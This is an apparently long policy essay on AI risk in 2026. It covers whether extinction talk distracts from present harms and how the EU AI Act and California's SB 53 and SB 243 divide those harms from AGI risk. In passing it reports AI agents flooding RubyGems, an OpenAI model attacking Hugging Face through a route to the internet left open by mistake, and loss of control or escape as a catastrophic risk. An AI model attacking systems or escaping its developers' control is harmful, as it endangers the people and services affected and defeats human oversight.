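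Much of this argument is about the period after AGI arrives, because software that can replace workers, officials and soldiers is close to the definition of AGI. The present evidence on jobs is at most an early, weak sign of such replacement. Companies are hiring fewer junior staff in some occupations, but nearly all companies still depend on human workers, and governments still depend on taxing those workers' pay. The part of the argument about democracy has no stronger support so far, since American voters replaced the majority in both houses of Congress in November 2026.

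### Shocks that societies have survived

Modern societies have come through much worse shocks than anything AI has yet caused. About a quarter of American workers were unemployed in 1933, and that March the government closed every bank in the country for about a week. The closure disrupted payments badly enough to briefly meet part of the definition of collapse, but elections, courts and the federal government continued. Covid pushed US unemployment to nearly 15% in April 2020, and by the end of 2021 it was below 4%.

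The Citrini scenario looks less extreme against this history. Its unemployment rate of 10.2% is barely higher than the 10% that the United States reached in October 2009, and the S&P 500 fell by more than half between 2007 and 2009. The memo describes great hardship, but Americans have lived through similar unemployment and market losses without losing the basic functions of their society.

A society can also suffer a disaster without collapsing. German unemployment rose to around six million in early 1932, and Hitler became chancellor the following January, though the trains and banks kept running. Historians cite other causes for his rise too, but the case shows that political consequences can be far worse than the economic damage that contributes to them.

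Job losses from AI might be harder to recover from than those in earlier recessions. After those recessions, companies rehired people because they needed them to produce more, but a company that has automated a job may never need a person in it again. Governments may also have less money to help. They borrowed heavily in 2020, and the Bank of England says that rising public debt is reducing their capacity to respond to future shocks.

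Berger doubts the first of these reasons. He argues that people who predict both very rapid growth and mass unemployment rarely explain what the extra output is for. If AI makes an economy much richer, owners and governments will want to spend the money, and some of that spending may create jobs. His argument is persuasive as long as there are tasks that people do better or that customers prefer people to do, but it would be much weaker if AI could do everything.

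### Telling strain from a path to collapse

Several kinds of evidence would suggest that strain was turning into something worse.

| Area | Strain | Signs of a path to collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Young people take longer to find jobs in exposed occupations | Experienced workers lose jobs too, unemployment stays high after the economy recovers, and tax revenue no longer covers support for people without work |
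| Finance | Share prices fall and some AI companies default | Payments stop, and governments cannot borrow enough to restore them |
| Security | An attack closes part of a service for a few days | Attacks on electricity, hospitals or banks come faster than engineers can repair the damage |
| Politics | Protests, lawsuits and isolated attacks | Organised groups use violence repeatedly, officials resign out of fear, or the losers of elections refuse to leave office |

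The speed of recovery matters more than the size of any one shock. The Covid recession was deep, but employment began to recover within months. A series of smaller shocks would be more dangerous if each one took longer to overcome than the last, as Kasirzadeh's theory also predicts. None of the signs in the right-hand column would prove that AI was responsible, so investigators would have to check whether the damage was worst in the places and occupations that used AI most.

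Governments publish figures on unemployment and bond markets at least monthly, so a change in either would soon be visible. They know much less about attacks by AI agents. The agents flooded RubyGems in May 2026, but the public learned whose they were only in September, when the non-profit Nightingale Collective published its investigation. According to Muncaster, the group understood that OpenAI had never told the RubyGems community. As long as companies can keep such incidents secret, outsiders cannot tell whether attacks are becoming more frequent or their damage harder to repair.

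## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

According to the distraction argument, talk of human extinction takes attention and money away from present problems, such as AI agents that break into companies' systems or young people who can't find office work, so governments do less about them than they should. The argument has been common since 2023, but few of its proponents offer evidence for it. The main experiments on the question found that reading about extinction does not consistently make people less worried about present harms. Such talk could still distract newspapers, donors or legislatures, but much less is known about its effect on them.

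### How its proponents put it

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause. Nine days later, four researchers who had worked on "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models, replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They objected that the letter addressed none of the harm AI was already doing, including the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products do.

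In June 2023, *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the editorial's two main reasons. The first is that stories about all-powerful machines encourage countries to race for the technology, which brings companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The second is that such stories let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and exclude other people.

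The warnings of September 2026 revived the argument. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), the science writer Philip Ball lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright violations and political deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation. He cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who thinks claims about existential threats may obscure such dangers, intentionally or not. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, published three weeks later, he complains that journalists and politicians have let the AI industry set the terms of the debate.

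Others made milder versions of the same complaint. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe, but he also argued in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse (Marcus, 2026). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, told Axios that people should obviously worry about the apocalypse, but he feared the subject was "stealing all the attention" from jobs policy (Mills, 2026). He wants governments to encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them.

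Ball also thinks talk of doom leads people to blame the wrong party. Many reports of the attack on Hugging Face said OpenAI's model had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. This is a good objection to the reporting, but it is about who gets blamed, not whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could kill everyone, he cited the same attack, so in this case a conversation about extinction drew national attention to a real security failure.

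### What displacement would look like

Talk of extinction might draw public concern, media coverage, research money or legislative time away from present harms. Some of these are scarcer than others. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence has less time for deepfakes.

Present harms can receive a smaller share of attention without receiving less of it. Suppose a newspaper normally runs ten stories about AI a week, nine on present harms and one on extinction. After a famous warning about extinction, it runs 20, with 12 on present harms and eight on extinction. The share on present harms has fallen from 90% to 60%, but the number has risen from nine to 12. Whether the warning displaced any stories on present harms depends on how many the paper would have run without it. If it would have run 14, the warning displaced two, and if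 it would have run nine, the warning added three.

Most of the debate, on both sides, lacks this comparison with what would otherwise have happened. In 2023 Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, tried to fill the gap with indicators of whether present harms were losing attention or support. They covered new policies, Google searches, the social media followers of AI ethics advocates, grants to AI ethics organisations and a comparison with environmentalism. Grunewald considered each indicator weak by itself but found little sign of displacement overall. Swoboda and colleagues rely on this work, and newer data are now available for some of the indicators.

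### Public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few lines of text. A second group read only about immediate harms, a third read only about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. The main questions were whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely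 it was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened.

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about 6% to 7% of the scale's range. If the distraction argument were right about public opinion, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms.

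| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
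| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this far from zero if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some effects by luck. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only clear result in the table is an increase in concern about immediate harms.

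The fall of 0.42 points in the second study is the best evidence for the distraction argument. It narrowly misses the threshold and is about 5% of the scale. People who had read about extinction may have thought biased software mattered less by comparison, which would be a mild form of what critics fear. But the effect did not appear in the third study, which had more participants and used the same question, so it was probably due to chance.

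Participants in every group thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The scale stops at 10, so someone who gives mass job losses a 9 has little room to show that extinction would be worse.

The findings supported a change of mind that Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic and one of the computer scientists behind *AI as Normal Technology*, had already announced. When the paper appeared, he said he had been wrong about the distraction argument, a view he had reached more than a year earlier. He distinguished between distracting individuals and distracting the campaigns that influence policy, and thought neither had happened. In his view, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited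 from each other's work despite being unwilling to cooperate.

The experiments have limits. Reading five headlines in a survey is very different from reading months of news about extinction. The control group read nothing, but in ordinary life someone who skips an article about extinction may read one about deepfakes instead. The main questions also let people rate everything highly, so they measure worry better than priorities. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of attention to present ones.

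A survey of the public also cannot show what editors, foundations or parliaments will do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, criticises influential agendas for governing AI. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that these agendas can leave documented harms in a "visibility gap". This could happen even if every voter remained worried about those harms.

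Google searches show what people look up without being prompted by a survey. Grunewald found that searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, and also estimated how searches for existential risk affected searches for other topics. For each standard deviation increase in interest in existential risk, interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, appeared to rise by 0.3 standard deviations, while interest in copyright appeared to fall by the same amount. Most of the other effects were close to zero. These estimates assume that no hidden cause influenced both sets of searches, an assumption that is unlikely to hold. People also search for "copyright" for many reasons unrelated to AI.

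Using newer data, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that searches for "AI extinction" had remained extremely low despite the famous letters and Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a teenager had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Extinction had evidently not taken up all the public's attention, and a present harm did more than any of the warnings to make people look up regulation. These data end before September 2026.

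### Media coverage

Most news about the dangers of AI in the years around the first warnings was not about extinction. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to extract 47,731 harmful effects of AI mentioned in 16,312 of the articles. Of the six categories of risk they found, societal risks were the most common and existential risks came fifth, ahead of only environmental ones.

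The same researchers studied news coverage in six countries in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), using different categories. Socioeconomic and environmental risks were the most common overall. American outlets on the left wrote most about these risks, while those on the right wrote most about criminals and other malicious users. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a study of three leading American newspapers, found that they emphasised AI's everyday uses and current effects over speculation about the future.

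These results are evidence against extinction having dominated the news, but they do not measure whether warnings about it displaced other stories. An average over almost three years could hide several weeks in which they did. Allaham and colleagues could not read most articles behind paywalls, and they counted a front-page story the same as a short item at the back. Hoes and Gilardi note that alarmist coverage of AI often draws on existential themes, so the most prominent stories may differ from the typical ones.

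Talk of extinction seems most likely to have displaced coverage of present harms in September 2026, when Coxon and Hinton took up time on CNN and the BBC that producers could have given to a victim of fraud. But producers might equally have filled that time with the election or the war in the Middle East, in which case AI's present harms lost no coverage.

### Research money

Donors now give far more to prevent AI catastrophes than to deal with present harms. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, donated $409 million to the field in 2025. It expected to give about $1 billion in 2026 for catastrophic risks in general, not just those from AI. Manifund describes many of its numbers as best guesses.

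The largest recent commitment on the other side is Humanity AI, which ten American foundations launched in October 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Philanthropic Giants Unite on $500 Million Ethical AI Effort* (2025) reports that they promised $500 million over five years. The average of $100 million a year is a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend in 2026. According to the MacArthur Foundation, one of the ten, the money is for work on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security.

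A gap this large makes the complaint about resources understandable, but it does not show that one field took money from the other. Coefficient Giving gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who also support many other causes. If they had never heard of AI risk, they might have funded more malaria nets rather than research on biased hiring software. A better test is whether foundations that already supported AI ethics moved their money elsewhere.

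The available figures suggest that talk of extinction did not reduce funding for work on present harms. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, after the extinction statement. The average annual amount rose from about $114,000 to about $443,000. Ford also renewed its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded. In 2026 that institute and the AI Now Institute, another critic of the industry, each received $500,000 from Humanity AI, according to the website Causeartist. Anxiety about extinction may even have helped by making AI seem important to foundations that had ignored it.

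Grants to a few well-known organisations are weak evidence about a whole field. They don't cover government research budgets, or students who might have studied discrimination but chose the control of superintelligence. Work on present harms also overlaps with work on extinction risk. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, includes AI's effect on young people in the same programme as model safety.

### Legislative time

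Swoboda and colleagues break the distraction argument into two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects on business and politics. The second is that these effects, if real, distract society from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it and whether it would distract anyone.

| Supposed effect of the talk | What Swoboda and colleagues conclude |
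|---|---|
| It increases hype and investment in AI | Investment rose sharply, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation |
| Executives dominate policy debates and call for self-regulation | Executives are prominent, but mainly because they already had money and power |
| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | There is little evidence of this, and companies react quickly to present failures that embarrass them |
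| Politicians write laws for future AI | Recent American measures dealt with present harms too |

They find no good evidence that talk of existential risk caused any of the four effects. They are less dismissive of the second premise. They say that companies that lobby for self-regulation could well distract from present harms, as could a company that discussed only imaginary future systems. Some trade-offs may also be unavoidable. For example, removing prejudice from training data might be a priority for someone worried about bias but nearly useless to someone worried about a machine seizing power. They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported", but accept that some distraction is possible.

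One of the paper's authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. That is a reason to check the paper's evidence carefully. Its evidence on legislation is thin, consisting mainly of California's laws on deepfakes and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which covered bias, fraud and job losses as well as more distant dangers. These examples show that politicians did not ignore present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

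One of the paper's examples can support either side. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a Californian bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models, and Swoboda and colleagues treat the veto as proof that politicians were not preoccupied with such risks. But the legislature had already passed the bill, and its members had spent time on it that they could have spent on something else.

International meetings give the distraction argument some support. At the British summit in November 2023, three of the four round-table discussions about risks covered topics related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already working on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues add that environmental summits likewise concentrate on global warming rather than local air pollution. That makes the choice reasonable,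 but ministers and officials have limited time for AI, and a large summit uses a lot of it.

Some legislators have explicitly tried not to be distracted. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not keep policymakers from dealing with cyberattacks, child abuse images and disinformation. The committee also said that catastrophe could not be ruled out. In Washington, the House's Republican leaders kept to their plan for a bill on data centres in the week after Coxon's warning. Neither case suggests that the legislature had forgotten about the present, but two cases are too few to say much about legislatures in general.

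### Why concrete harms move people more

Campaigners who want the public to demand AI rules would probably do better to talk about jobs and children than about extinction. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages, so they could not call everything important.

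Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk did worst overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last among most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced. The results depend partly on the wording. For example, one unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

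The survey measured which messages people find most compelling, not whether one message weakens the effect of another. So even if it suggests that campaigns about extinction waste people's attention, it doesn't show that they distract from present harms. Someone can find a warning about extinction unconvincing and remain just as worried about their job after hearing it. If most people pay little attention to such warnings, the warnings are unlikely to crowd out other concerns. The survey therefore fits well with what Hoes and Gilardi found.

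Talk of extinction can still have an opportunity cost. A group that spends its whole budget on advertisements about superintelligence might have won more support for regulation with advertisements about chatbots and teenagers. Choosing a poor message is a different fault from drawing concern away from teenagers. Trippenbach and colleagues themselves want to reduce existential risk, and they recommend concrete messages partly to build demand for rules that would also help reduce it.

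The survey asked which messages would make people act, but did not check whether anyone signed a petition or contacted a representative. In focus groups, people who cared a lot about jobs rarely connected them with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Extinction may also matter more to experts and officials than to the public. If so, it could take up government time even though most voters have little interest in it.

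### Do present harms distract from AGI?

The distraction argument can also be made in reverse. Someone who thinks AI may soon threaten everyone's life could complain that legislators are spending their time on deepfakes while nobody prepares for AGI. The philosopher Huw Price provides part of the case for this in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which criticizes the *Nature* editorial. He argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

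Suppose investigating a danger costs $1 million and would prevent the damage. The investigation is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 10% when the damage would be $10 million, or above one in a million when the damage would be $1 trillion.

Price illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals in its boosters fail, but managers overruled them. The engineers could not be certain, but wrongly ignoring them would be much worse than delaying the launch. Price thinks *Nature* made a similar mistake, which he calls "little short of reckless". Its editors dismissed the fears of leading AI researchers as "fearmongering" and questioned their motives, although they lacked the expertise to rule the danger out.

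Price's argument is persuasive against anyone who wants people to stop discussing extinction. It is less helpful for deciding how to divide a budget. A danger need only clear a low bar for a government to look into it, but how much to spend depends on what the spending would achieve. Precautions can also do great harm themselves. Bostrom, for example, fears a permanent ban on AI. Price wants the same community to work on both extinction and present harms, because attending to only one would be like "tying one hand behind our back".

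Price also does not show that attention to present harms has held back preparation for AGI. Funding for AI safety is large and growing quickly, which suggests otherwise. Hoes and Gilardi could have tested whether attention to present harms distracts from extinction risk, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but they report only the effects of the extinction headlines. Newsom's veto is the clearest example in favour of Price's claim, though concern for other risks was only part of the explanation. He objected that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked smaller, specialised ones that could be just as disruptive, but he also worried about the burden on California's companies.

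Grunewald suspected that people argue about distraction because they disagree about the size of the risks. Someone who is sure that AI will never threaten humanity will think time spent on extinction is wasted, even if nobody would have spent that time on bias, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will think it is badly needed. Measuring whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms can correct false claims about where attention has gone, but it cannot settle the disagreement about risk.

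### What nobody has tested

Researchers have directly tested only one of the four kinds of displacement, the loss of public concern. For media coverage, research money and legislative time, they have described how much each subject receives but have not established how much it would have received otherwise. Legislative time is the largest gap in the evidence, because it is the scarcest of the three and the studies contain no count of hearings or debates.

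The warnings of September 2026 would make such a count possible, because they began on a known date and few people outside the companies could have expected them. A researcher could compare the number of congressional hearings, bills and news stories about fraud, bias and deepfakes in the months before and after 8 September, and make the same comparison for subjects unrelated to AI to account for the recess and the election. Grants would take longer to study, since foundations often decide on them months in advance.

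## Can the law separate present harms from AGI risk?

Legislators short of time could deal with deepfakes in one law and superintelligence in another, and avoid choosing between them. People who argue against alarm rely on something like this, because they want governments to act on present harms and treat AGI risk separately. The European Union and California have both tried it. Their rules suit risks that stay in one category, such as biased hiring software. Hacking is harder to categorize, because in 2026 it went from a predicted risk of future models to a series of real attacks. California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report the most serious of them.

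### What "near-term" and "long-term" mean

People who argue about AI often talk as if everyone knew which problems are near-term and which are long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that researchers use these words for four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from AI that exists now or from much more advanced AI.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society are immediate or lie far in the future.
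- Certainty: whether people understand the problem fairly well or have to speculate about it.
- Extremity: whether to consider harm of any size or concentrate on the largest.

All four are matters of degree, and writers often switch between them without noticing. For example, one guide to AI policy defines near-term issues by time, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues by technology, as those that would arise only with much more advanced AI.

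This causes misunderstandings. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superhuman AI was no threat to humanity, and cited a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Two other researchers replied that Bostrom, his main target, had never assumed superhuman AI was close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the real disagreement was about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet. They also worry that researchers neglect questions that fit neither camp, such as whether today's algorithms could make some inequalities permanent.

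The table places four examples on their scales. The placements are rough, and people who disagree about AI would move some of them.

| Example | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Existing and often simple | Immediate, but a lost career can affect someone for decades | High | Moderate for each person, large if many employers use the same tool |
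| Sexual deepfake app | Existing image generators | Immediate, though images can circulate for years | High | Severe for the victim, no threat to society as a whole |
| Model that finds software flaws | Frontier models of 2026 | Immediate | High for the ability, low for how much damage it will do | From one stolen file to a failed power grid |
| Loss of control over an advanced system | Mostly beyond today's models, though smaller failures have happened | Unknown date, possibly permanent | Low and disputed | Possibly extinction |

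The first and last examples are easy to tell apart. The model that finds software flaws is harder to classify because its capabilities are already dangerous and could cause a catastrophe. Prunkl and Whittlestone, writing in 2020, could reasonably have put it in the "long-term" group, because no AI system could then find and exploit serious flaws in well-tested software by itself.

### Where laws draw the line

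A law needs a simpler test than four sliding scales, because a company has to know which rules apply before it sells a product. In most AI laws, the rules depend on what people use the AI for, how powerful the model is or how big the developer is.

A rule about use applies to anyone who uses AI for a stated purpose, such as choosing whom to hire, no matter how simple the software is. This approach suits present harms because the purpose largely determines who could be harmed. It is a poor fit for a general-purpose model, since the same model can write a poem or attack a server.

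A rule about a model's power usually relies on the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, because developers can estimate that number before anyone tests what the model can do. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and California's threshold for a frontier model is ten times higher. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations (6 × 2 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³), which is above the EU's threshold but below California's.

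The computing power used to train a model is only a rough guide to how dangerous it is. In Anthropic's tests, its small Haiku 4.5 model wrote the same exploit code as Fable 5. A threshold based on training compute alone can therefore miss a small model that is good at one dangerous task, and it covers huge models that aren't good at anything harmful.

Rules based on size spare start-ups the cost of compliance. California and New York both set the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a small laboratory with rich investors could train a very capable model before it had many customers.

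In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes also limiting the law to specific dangers. Computing power would determine which models an independent body must test, but the tests would cover only cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only because of those dangers. This would keep a regulator with drastic powers out of ordinary disputes over bias or copyright, but the list would need updating whenever a new danger appeared.

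### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, uses several of these tests at once. It bans a few practices, including social scoring that treats people unfairly, AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and systems that exploit someone's age or disability. These bans, which have applied since February 2025, concern what the AI does.

A longer list of uses counts as high-risk. It includes AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place, AI used in policing, migration and the courts, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. Companies that sell high-risk systems must manage the risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and make sure a person can oversee the system. A biased hiring tool would fall under these rules.

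The third part of the Act covers general-purpose models regardless of how they are used. All developers of these models must document how they work, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce the dangers, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists cyberattacks, loss of control, chemical and biological incidents, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights among these dangers. The rules for advanced AI therefore cover some present harms too.

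The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions problems in keeping models under control and aligned with human intentions, which are a large part of what people who fear superintelligence worry about. Some of the Act's admirers overlooked this. *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, a January 2024 commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, praised EU legislators for regulating actual systems in hiring, health care and public administration, and for resisting alarm about superintelligence. It correctly noted that the Act does not mention extinction.

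### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules for high-risk uses were due to start. It postponed those rules and added a new ban.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| First set of banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
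| General-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of those model rules by the Commission | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Labels on deepfakes and notices that a chatbot is AI | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on "nudification" apps and AI child sexual abuse material | None | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
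| High-risk AI in products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |

Providers of AI systems already on sale in August 2026 also got four more months to add machine-readable marks to the content their systems generate, according to a summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

The duties to guard against cyberattacks and loss of control started on time, but the duties to protect job applicants and borrowers will start 16 months late. People who want present harms to come first would want the opposite order. Even after the delayed duties start, a company may keep selling a high-risk system without meeting them if the system was already on the market and its design stays the same, according to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). A supplier of hiring software therefore has a reason to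 launch its product before December 2027 and then leave the design unchanged.

Fear of AGI does not seem to have caused the delay. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late, countries had not set up the necessary authorities in time, and companies would face much higher costs if the duties started anyway. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presents the whole package as a way to make Europe more competitive. Industry wanted relief from the part of the Act that affected the most companies.

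This is a problem for the argument that governments should start with present harms because the evidence for them is better. Good evidence that biased hiring tools exist does not make them easy to regulate. Thousands of companies sell or use high-risk systems, and each member state needs staff who can inspect them. The rules for the more speculative danger were easier to put into operation because only a few companies train the most powerful models, and one office in Brussels supervises them all.

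People whom AI harms today still have legal protection in the EU. Existing laws on discrimination and data protection apply to a hiring tool, for example, and the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to mistake the amendment for a broad pause. The Omnibus also made the law much stricter in one area.

### The ban on nudification apps

Nudification apps turn a person's ordinary photograph into a realistic sexual image. Early in 2026, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok caused worldwide outrage by producing such images without the consent of those shown. The EU banned nudification apps after this outrage, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). The same provision bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7%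 of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

The ban covers apps built for this purpose. It also covers general image generators sold without reasonable safeguards if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such images. The regulation suggests removing images from the training data, teaching the model to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the forbidden images. The ban excludes cartoons, medical images and pictures the person has explicitly consented to.

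Parliament and the member states agreed on the ban within months of the scandal, so it is a good test of the difference between speed and panic. The ban fits the harm closely, and the AI Act already required regular reviews of the list of banned practices. The preamble gives reasons for the ban but few figures on how often people make such images. The procedure was the weakest part, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus before the scandal and so could not have weighed the costs of a ban in its original proposal. According to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026), the public can comment on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, five weeks after companies had to start complying. That is a small fault compared with the secret letter that shut down Fable 5.

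The ban has applied only since 2 December 2026, so it is too early to tell whether it works. Its rules for general image generators already make it harder to separate policy on present harms from policy on AGI risk. They require developers to test what a general-purpose model can do and build safeguards into it, and developers use the same methods to stop a model from helping with biological weapons.

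### Two laws in California

California wrote separate laws for frontier developers and companion chatbots. Governor Newsom signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025 and the second, SB 243, two weeks later. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act resembles SB 53.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Operators of companion chatbots | Frontier developers above $500 million in revenue |
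| Main concern | Catastrophes | Suicide, self-harm and harm to children | Catastrophes |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Injured users, in court | Attorney General |
| Penalty or damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

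SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a danger that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists three ways a model could do so: giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

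Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce these risks. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally, which matters because a company may run its most capable model for months before selling it. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who reveal serious dangers.

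The law requires each company to write its own framework and follow it, but does not say how safe a model has to be. The first public accusation of a violation came in February 2026, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework required special safeguards against deception and sabotage for models with high cybersecurity risk, and the group said OpenAI had not used them. According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act independently for long periods, but admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". The Attorney General's office said only that it was committed to enforcing state law.

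If that accusation led to a case, a court would have to interpret a document that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite. A company has an incentive to promise little, because a vague promise is harder to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law requires little, since a company can choose almost any plan as long as it is honest about it. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

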